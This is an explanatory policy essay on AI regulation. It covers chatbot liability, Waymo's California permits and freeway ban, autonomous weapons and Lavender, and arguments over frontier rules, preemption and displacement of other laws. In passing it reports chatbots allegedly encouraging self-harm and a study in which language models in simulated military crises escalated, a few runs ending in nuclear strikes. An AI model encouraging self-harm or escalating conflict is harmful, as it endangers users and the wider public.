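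The threat of liability seems to have changed some products already. After the early lawsuits, Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The service did not repeat the conduct alleged in Kentucky's suit when Oberoi (2026) tested it in October, as reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*. Meta agreed in August to stronger protections for children in an $18 billion settlement over social media. But a company needs money to pay damages, and Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) notes that the company had trouble earning revenue and also faced lawsuits. It is selling some assets to Disney for $20 million, according to *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (NewsRadio WFLA, 2026). Mandatory insurance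 would protect later claimants better.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give victims a clearer claim for products sold from 9 December 2026, because it treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. It excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so someone who runs a companion chatbot on a model downloaded from a hobbyist may have nobody to sue.

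## Driverless cars and autonomous weapons

A company can release a chatbot without asking anyone's permission, and the courts deal with any injuries afterwards. A driverless taxi in California needs permission from two state agencies before it can carry a paying passenger. Like the taxi, a weapon that finds and attacks its own targets is usually a narrow system that can kill, but no outside authority licenses it.

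### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permits in three stages. A company first tests its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy them commercially. Under rules adopted in April 2026, cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage and heavy trucks 500,000, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

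In its application for deployment, the company must define where and when the cars will drive, including the area, the types of road and the weather. It must also certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside those conditions, and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the full rules, allows the department to consult outside experts about the safety case. The department approves the application once the evidence satisfies it that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury.

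The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately decides whether a company may charge fares. In November 2025, the DMV expanded the area where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, may operate, but Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to offer paid rides in San Diego (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). The CPUC (2026) approved another Waymo filing in August.

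A company with a deployment permit must send the DMV its crash reports and, every quarter, report how far its cars drove and how often they got stuck. Each car must keep sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

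The company needs new approval to add an area or type of road, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. The DMV can also restrict the permit by reducing the fleet size, hours or roads, or by requiring a person in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice but can act at once against an "imminent hazard". The company can then have a hearing within 21 days of requesting one, and the order stays in force in the meantime.

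### The freeway ban of November 2026

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety agency NHTSA, attributes the incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars for a software update, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

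The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's later recall papers list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In early November, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another car tried to overtake Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

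On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways by restricting both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026)). A DMV spokesman told KQED that cars had kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

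Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, where California has no authority. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned police directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no fix at the end of the month.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so the DMV acted before this fault hurt anyone. The fault was still dangerous at highway speeds. Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted in TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban*, points out that it is very hard to kill someone at 25 miles an hour and very easy at 65. A car has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy at 65 miles an hour as at 25.

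The DMV could have been stricter earlier, since the June fix failed. TechSpot reports that this time Waymo must submit its fix for review before the cars return. The open recall also lets the department suspend every affected car immediately, which would take Waymo off California's streets altogether. Restricting the cars only on freeways is reasonable if they are as safe on city streets as Waymo believes.

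### How much safer Waymo's cars are

Waymo's analysis of driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in November. The distances Waymo lists for five cities add up to 271 million miles. Waymo also reports 357 fewer airbag crashes, an 82% reduction, which implies that human drivers would have had about 435 (357 / 0.82).

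| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 435 | about 78 | 82% |

Waymo takes its own crash data from reports it must file under federal rules, and its data on human drivers from police crash records and state mileage data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched the human data to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The comparison counts every crash regardless of fault.

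These figures don't answer the DMV's concern, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways. The method also counts only crashes, so Waymo's score doesn't change when a car drives at speed past a road crew or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Federal investigators are examining why most of Waymo's school bus violations came after an update meant to prevent them, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). They are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

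The evidence is thinner for the worst crashes. With only about three serious ones, the true reduction could be anywhere between roughly 85% and 99%. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock calculated in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. Waymo has only just driven that far, and its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles.

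Most of the analysis comes from Waymo's own researchers. The insurer Swiss Re worked with them on a 2024 study of 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Swiss Re's involvement is useful because insurers have their own records, but Waymo employees co-wrote the study. The journalist Timothy B. Lee independently read the reports of Waymo's 23 most serious crashes up to 2024 and found that in 16 of them another driver had rear-ended the Waymo. Anyone can repeat this check because the crash reports are public.

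The case that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on city streets is strong. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the distance Americans drive each year. The objection is weak because a sample's reliability depends on its own size, and 435 expected crashes is plenty.

### Why the licence works and whether a model could have one

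The DMV could ban freeway driving without stopping city rides because the permit covers a single task, divided by place and type of road. A general-purpose model has no such divisions. The same model writes software, comforts teenagers and designs proteins, and the abilities behind one use often support the others. A regulator could license a model for one purpose, such as reading X-rays, but that would be a use-based rule with an approval step.

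Driving also has outcomes that outsiders can count. Crashes leave evidence, the company knows the mileage, and there are decades of data on human drivers for comparison. These records are more useful after approval than before it. At the human rate in Waymo's figures, 50,000 test miles would produce an average of 0.08 airbag crashes, and even a system five times as dangerous would have about a two-in-three chance of finishing the test without one. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case at first, and it learns how safe the cars are from later reports.

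Regulators would find both steps harder for chatbots. Only the company knows how many conversations take place, users may not recognise a harmful answer, and in a case like Adam Raine's nobody can easily say what would have happened without the chatbot. Some other uses of AI are easier to check, as driving is. A hospital, for example, can compare a model's diagnoses with what patients turned out to have.

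Waymo owns every car it operates and updated its whole fleet within two weeks in June. A developer that runs a model on its own computers is as easy to find and can change or withdraw the model as quickly. Release approval for frontier models, which US senators have been negotiating, could therefore rely on the developer's control, but that would not work for an open-weight model, which the developer no longer controls.

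The power to withdraw a permit also has to be credible, and Waymo has good reason to take the freeway order seriously given what happened to its main rival, Cruise. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the DMV found that the company had withheld part of the video. Cruise lost its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to a California Assembly paper, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis a year later.

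A limit on frontier training would not have kept Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. Their driving software is built for one task, so the frontier laws do not cover it, and the fault was in how it recognised and ranked road hazards.

### Military exclusions in AI laws

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each one. Some of these weapons are decades old. Israel's Harpy, from around 1990, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Newer drones in Ukraine use image recognition to stay on a target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal.

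Image recognition takes very little training compute. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, needs about 8 × 10^9 operations to process a picture and roughly three times that to learn from it. Its usual training goes through 1.28 million pictures 90 times:

3 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.28 × 10^6) × 90 = 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP

The European threshold of 10^25 operations is more than three million times higher. A drone's software may need more training compute, but the amount would still be far below any frontier threshold.

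The EU's AI Act would not cover such a weapon even if it were larger. The Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. According to its explanatory text, this is because national security remains the responsibility of member states and international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force. The Act still covers systems sold for both civilian and military purposes. The developer of a general-purpose model sold in Europe also still has duties for that model, but the Act does not govern how an army uses it in a weapon.

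California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer need not plan for deaths that the US military lawfully causes with its model. New York's law uses the same definition.

There are respectable reasons for these exclusions. A state legislature cannot command the US military, and a published safety case would help an enemy defeat the weapon. But governments could keep the safety case secret and still assign approval to an independent body whose staff have security clearance. Some already use such bodies to oversee their intelligence agencies.

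Armed forces mostly approve their own weapons. The laws of war require them to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Many countries are also bound by treaty to review whether new weapons can comply. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the Pentagon can waive this requirement for urgent military need.

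This is the nearest military equivalent to a DMV permit. Its weakness is that one department develops, approves and uses the weapon, and nobody outside that department receives anything like Waymo's crash reports.

### The Geneva talks

On 21 November 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

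The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Both have long argued that the existing laws of war apply to these weapons. Those laws do apply, but they do not specify how much control a person must keep over an attack, which is the main point in dispute.

More than 120 countries support a treaty on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban those that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the kinds of target and on where and how long the weapons operate. These limits resemble the conditions in a driving permit, and engineers could build many of them into a weapon.

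The conference works by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did. That ban greatly reduced the use of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and several of Russia's neighbours have withdrawn since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would face the same difficulty, perhaps more severely, because a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous and inspectors could not easily detect the change.

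### Lavender and the rules for its use

Lavender is an Israeli system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. The main account is *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system learned the characteristics of known militants and then gave most people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

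These officers said the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found about 90% of them correct, and then let staff adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The officers also said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Suppose an army makes 100 such strikes under a limit of 15. With a 10% error rate, ten strikes would target the wrong person. Halving the error rate would correct five of those targets, but even with no errors, the rules would permit up to 1,500 civilian deaths.

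The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, that analysts examine each target independently, and that officers assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. The New York Times separately reported in December 2024 that an order issued at the start of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. This report supports the claim about the limit on civilian deaths more than the claim about 20-second reviews.

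If the officers are right, the most important decisions were how long people would spend on each name and how many civilian deaths the army would accept. An autonomous weapons treaty might not have covered Lavender, because people still approved the strikes. Negotiators could set standards for human review as well as requiring that a human be present, but governments that resist binding rules on weapons are unlikely to welcome rules on their targeting staff.

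### General-purpose models in military use

Armed forces are also adopting frontier models. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These models can summarise intelligence, write software and help plan operations, and they could eventually direct groups of drones as agents.

A limit on frontier training would have some effect here. It could delay models that can run a complex operation with little supervision, and give armed forces more time to learn how existing models fail. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. All five showed some tendency to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how GPT-6 would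 behave, but they are a good reason to test a model in this role before relying on its advice.

The limit would not affect Lavender, the Harpy, a drone with a small image recogniser, or the frontier models that armed forces already have. Governments also might not apply the limit to themselves. A law that regulated only companies' commercial training might exempt a military project, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would bind the governments that joined it.

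Developers can set conditions on how armed forces use their models, but a government that dislikes those conditions can press the developer to drop them, or turn to another supplier or an open-weight model. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the Pentagon would treat the company as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

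A more durable rule would require whoever approves a strike to examine the underlying intelligence and record their reasons. It would apply equally to recommendations from Lavender and from a frontier model. It would slow down attacks, so commanders in a fast-moving war might resist it. An outside inspector would need access to the records to know whether they had complied.

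## Whether frontier rules displace other rules

The same legislators and officials work on rules for frontier models and rules for hiring software, nudify apps and military targeting, so these rules compete for their time. Some critics argue that frontier rules are taking priority, to the detriment of people whom AI already harms. Frontier rules could displace the others if warnings about extinction drew attention away from discrimination and deepfakes, or if regulators spent most of their time and staff on the largest models. They could also do so through preemption, if a federal frontier law overrode state laws on other subjects.

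### The distraction claim

Days after the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply on the site of DAIR, Gebru's research institute. The four had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argues that the harms from AI are already here and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

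Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, made the charge more specific that October, saying that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects nine such statements from 2023 and complains that almost nobody on either side offered evidence.

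In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies talk about future catastrophe because it makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they build. Tobacco companies, by contrast, responded to bad news about their products by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the talk of catastrophe helped weaken the EU's AI Act.

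*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) evaluates each step of claims like this separately. For example, critics say that talk of extinction brings hype and investment to AI. The paper examines whether the talk caused the investment, and whether more investment would distract anyone from present harms. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success could have led to both the investment and the fear of extinction.

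### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

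Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how large its impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was much less consistent.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
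|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. If existential stories distracted people, the changes would be mostly negative. Only one is negative, and its p-value was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger June experiment didn't reproduce this result. The unadjusted p-value implies that the true change in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a big drop in concern is unlikely.

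People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Hoes announced the result with the phrase "sci-fi doom", so she doesn't seem to have wanted to defend talk of extinction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post that takes existential risk seriously, points out that any bias would have run against the finding.

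The experiments are good evidence about what people say immediately after reading a few headlines, and weaker evidence about politics. The main test used separate ratings, so participants could say they were worried about every harm, whereas a committee with limited time has to choose. Reading five headlines also may not have the same effect as years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, gives much the same interpretation, that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

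Extinction warnings may not move the public much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and argue that such warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, while messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern. They want more public pressure for AI regulation, so they had no obvious reason to play down a message that worked.

### News coverage, grants and summits

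News editors have to choose between stories, so coverage of one AI harm can crowd out coverage of another. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them, compared with 25.3% for economic harms, 13.6% for privacy and 13.0% for discrimination. If any harms were crowded out, they may have been environmental ones, which appeared in only 1.9% of the articles.

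A language model did most of the sorting, and a manual check found that it put about 15% of a sample into a plainly wrong category. The shares also don't show what editors would have printed if nobody had warned of extinction. But existential risk clearly did not dominate the coverage, even in the period that included the 2023 letter.

*Attention on existential risk from AI* looked at what happened to the critics after the spring of 2023. Prominent researchers on present harms gained Twitter followers faster than before. When Google searches for existential risk rose, searches for AI and copyright fell slightly, but searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The post's author, who works in AI governance and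 is closer to the existential-risk side, calls all of this evidence weak. The grants are weak evidence mainly because foundations decide slowly, so a change of priorities in 2023 might not have affected their grants until later.

The same post concedes one case that supports the critics. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth combined democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments could deal better with present harms. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, provided that somebody does address present harms.

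### Federal attempts to override state laws

American states have passed most of the country's AI rules, so a federal override could remove many protections at once. In the broadest attempt, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill in 2025 that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The bill contained no frontier safety duties, so concern about frontier models is very unlikely to have been the reason for it.

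President Trump tried another way to override state AI laws in December 2025, when he signed an executive order, as Arroyo (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*. An executive order can't cancel a state law, but this one told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override them. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* explains that a draft of the order leaked in November had no exemptions, while the final order has some. Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* lists laws on children and on state governments' own use of AI among the exemptions.

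Those exemptions apply to the bill that officials were to draft and do not formally limit the lawsuits. They also do not cover discrimination law. In the order, the federal government gave Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as its example of a bad state law, alleging that the ban pushed AI models towards false results. This was a direct attack on a use-based rule, for reasons unrelated to extinction risk.

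By March 2026 the White House had narrowed its position. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a framework that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI but let them keep their general laws on children, fraud and consumer protection. This division between development and use has shaped the bills since then.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

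In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would create federal duties for frontier AI and, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

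According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal duties, which state attorneys general could help to enforce. It would also override California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's SB 942, which makes large AI companies mark the images, sound and video that their systems generate. States would keep their rules on the use of AI, along with product liability and their general laws on civil rights, employment, privacy and child abuse material.

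Opponents think the draft would do more damage than this. In *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, written for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie says that civil rights enforcement and protections for artists and children online are at stake. MacKenzie is right about artists, because the summaries required by AB 2013 can help them find out whether a company trained on their work, and partly right about civil rights. A state could still punish an employer for biased hiring, but the draft would probably override a law that made the developer examine its training data for bias, because that law would regulate development.

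The draft bill would leave California's chatbot and deepfake laws in place, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But it would weaken SB 942, which would make deepfakes harder to recognise. The draft offers voluntary federal standards instead, and a company whose customers want undetectable fakes has little reason to adopt them.

Obernolte's next bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dates from July and has a narrower override. States could not impose new duties on developers in the following areas:

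- disclosure of catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them;
- outside audits of that work;
- reports of safety and security incidents.

These are the main subjects of the three state frontier laws. California's whistleblower protection is not on the list and would probably survive, as would AB 2013, which has little to do with catastrophe. The bill expressly leaves states free to regulate the use of AI through civil rights, consumer, criminal and privacy law, and to protect minors from sexual content, self-harm and exploitation. The section on state laws has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft.

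| Proposal | State frontier laws | Discrimination | Children | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Open to federal lawsuits | Open to lawsuits, with Colorado as the example | Exempt from the planned override | No general exemption |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Federal duties replace them for three years | Rules on use survive, duties on training probably don't | Rules on use survive | Offences survive, part of California's marking law doesn't |
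| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Mostly overridden | Rules on use survive | Expressly protected | Rules on use survive |

The FRONTIER Act's clause on incident reports is broader than it needs to be. It covers safety incidents involving any AI model, including the failure of a safeguard, whether or not they are catastrophic. It might therefore block a state law requiring OpenAI to report the suicides of adults who had confided in ChatGPT, though it would not block a similar law about minors. Congress could avoid this by limiting the clause to catastrophic incidents.

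The bill's compute threshold leaves a second gap. It is set at 10^26 FLOP, and officials could raise that figure but not lower it. Federal duties would therefore miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. States might be able to cover those models, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models only. But elsewhere the bill refers to any "AI model", so a court could read it either way.

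Two more proposals are harder to assess. Stan reports that the Senate negotiators who want a power to block unsafe models would also override state AI laws, but they had published no text by mid-September. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. This bill would also override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic said that the wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

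The overrides have become narrower since 2025, and the narrower ones come with frontier duties. The duties don't deserve credit for the narrowing, since the Senate's 99 votes had already shown that a general ban could not pass. But the sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that Congress uses frontier rules to remove other protections. The bills would mostly displace state frontier law. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, takes a position that seems right. It opposes the June draft as written but would support a similar bill with a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers.

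### The postponement of the EU's high-risk duties

The critics' strongest example appears to be Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and public benefits, were due to start on the same day, but the July regulation that banned nudification tools postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For 16 months, the Commission can inspect OpenAI's models while employers can use hiring software without the Act's main checks.

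The stated reasons were practical. Many governments had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the duties. Companies also need technical standards to know, for example, how much testing for bias is enough, and the standards were late. The Commission had requested them from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the duties for general-purpose models. Committees of experts from companies and national organisations write the standards, not the Commission's AI Office. The general-purpose duties could start without the standards because developers had a code of practice to follow, although it was more than two months late.

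Lobbying also mattered. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year delay to the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses, so they were not offering to accept one set in exchange for delaying the other. The Commission refused at first, then in November proposed postponing only the high-risk duties. That choice favoured frontier rules, but the high-risk duties also affected far more companies, and far more of them were complaining.

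Kayser-Bril's chronology fits these events badly. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction in September 2023, more than two years before the proposed delay. The most serious attack on the Act in the months after that speech came from France, Germany and Italy, which threatened the frontier part of the Act by objecting to binding rules on the models themselves.

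Work on frontier rules may still have taken some staff time away from other rules. The AI Office supervised the code of practice for general-purpose models while also working on guidelines about which uses count as high-risk. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for those guidelines. More staff might have finished them sooner, but companies would still have lacked standards, and many countries would have lacked an enforcer. Frontier rules were at most a minor cause of the delay.

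### The UK institute's change of name

The evidence of displacement is clearer in Britain. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the institute initially studied AI's effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would prioritize weapons, cyberattacks and crime and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

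Bias was dropped from the remit of AISI, a well-funded public body, much as Bengio and colleagues dropped bias and privacy from their 2026 report. But the new remit also covers present harms, including fraud and the use of AI to make child abuse images, which are among the most common harms on record. Britain's data protection and equality regulators also kept their powers over discrimination. The loss was in research, and it matters most if nobody else has AISI's access to models.

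Funding for frontier work is growing in the United States too. Trahan's office says the June draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, up from $15 million now. Colorado's $46,190 for enforcing its act on automated decisions comes from a separate state budget, but it is an embarrassingly small sum if hiring software deserves serious oversight.

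### Laws that passed alongside frontier laws

States that passed frontier rules have also passed laws on how AI is used, which suggests that frontier rules don't displace other laws. California's governor signed the companion chatbot law SB 243 and a law against deepfake pornography within a few weeks of signing the frontier law SB 53 in 2025. In the month before he vetoed an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he signed 17 bills on generative AI, several of them on deepfakes. New York's chatbot law took effect in November 2025, a month before its governor signed the RAISE Act. Illinois already had a law on discrimination by AI in employment when it passed SB 315.

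Nationally, far more states have also passed other AI laws than frontier laws, which only three states have. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025. By Ballotpedia's count, 47 states had passed laws on deepfakes by then, most of them since the start of 2024, when existential risk was already a familiar subject.

Congress has likewise enacted the Take It Down Act but no frontier law. In January 2026 the Senate also passed a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Stan reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and is one of the negotiators on the frontier bill, cancelled a drafting session for that bill before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

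The number of laws is a poor measure of their strength. Deepfake laws are easy to pass because they are popular and most legitimate businesses lose nothing by them. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, which impose costs on ordinary employers and lenders, have done much worse. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before the original took effect. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, and Texas reduced its bill to a much lighter act that year.

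None of those three states had a frontier law, so a frontier law can't have been the reason. The complaint in all three was about burdens on business and innovation. California's governor vetoed a bill on automated management of workers in October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, but he objected because it covered even harmless tools. The opponents who defeat these bills are mostly employers and technology companies, and they would presumably oppose them just as hard if nobody worried about superintelligence.

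This is also the better argument that the two kinds of rule support each other. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes a 2023 working group at the Institute for Advanced Study, which held that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserve urgent attention. Supporters of either kind of rule face many of the same opponents and need some of the same things, such as incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and officials who understand the technology. But a group that cares only about frontier safety might accept an override of other state laws in exchange for a federal bill. The safety groups that Roll Call quotes deserve some credit for opposing the June draft over such an override.

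### Whether frontier rules serve the largest companies

Gebru's more recent criticism is about power. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, an interview with Duran (2026), she says the companies promise utopia if they control AI and threaten apocalypse if anyone else does. She connects this message to the share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and to the defence contracts they want, but she also says the companies now use it as an excuse for not selling shares. Her explanation is difficult to test because it fits whether or not the companies sell shares, though it may still be true.

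Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that each part of his plan would benefit Anthropic. Anthropic asks the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so its rivals would bear most of the new cost. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks inside a company can stay independent, because evaluators paid a fifth of what the company's staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf says bank supervision works only because governments impose it and can levy heavy fines.

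The charge that frontier rules keep small competitors out is weak against the three state laws, which exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from their main duties. The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold is lower, at $50 million, but the act only covers developers that have also spent $1 billion on AI over three years, and a start-up with that much to spend can afford to write a safety framework.

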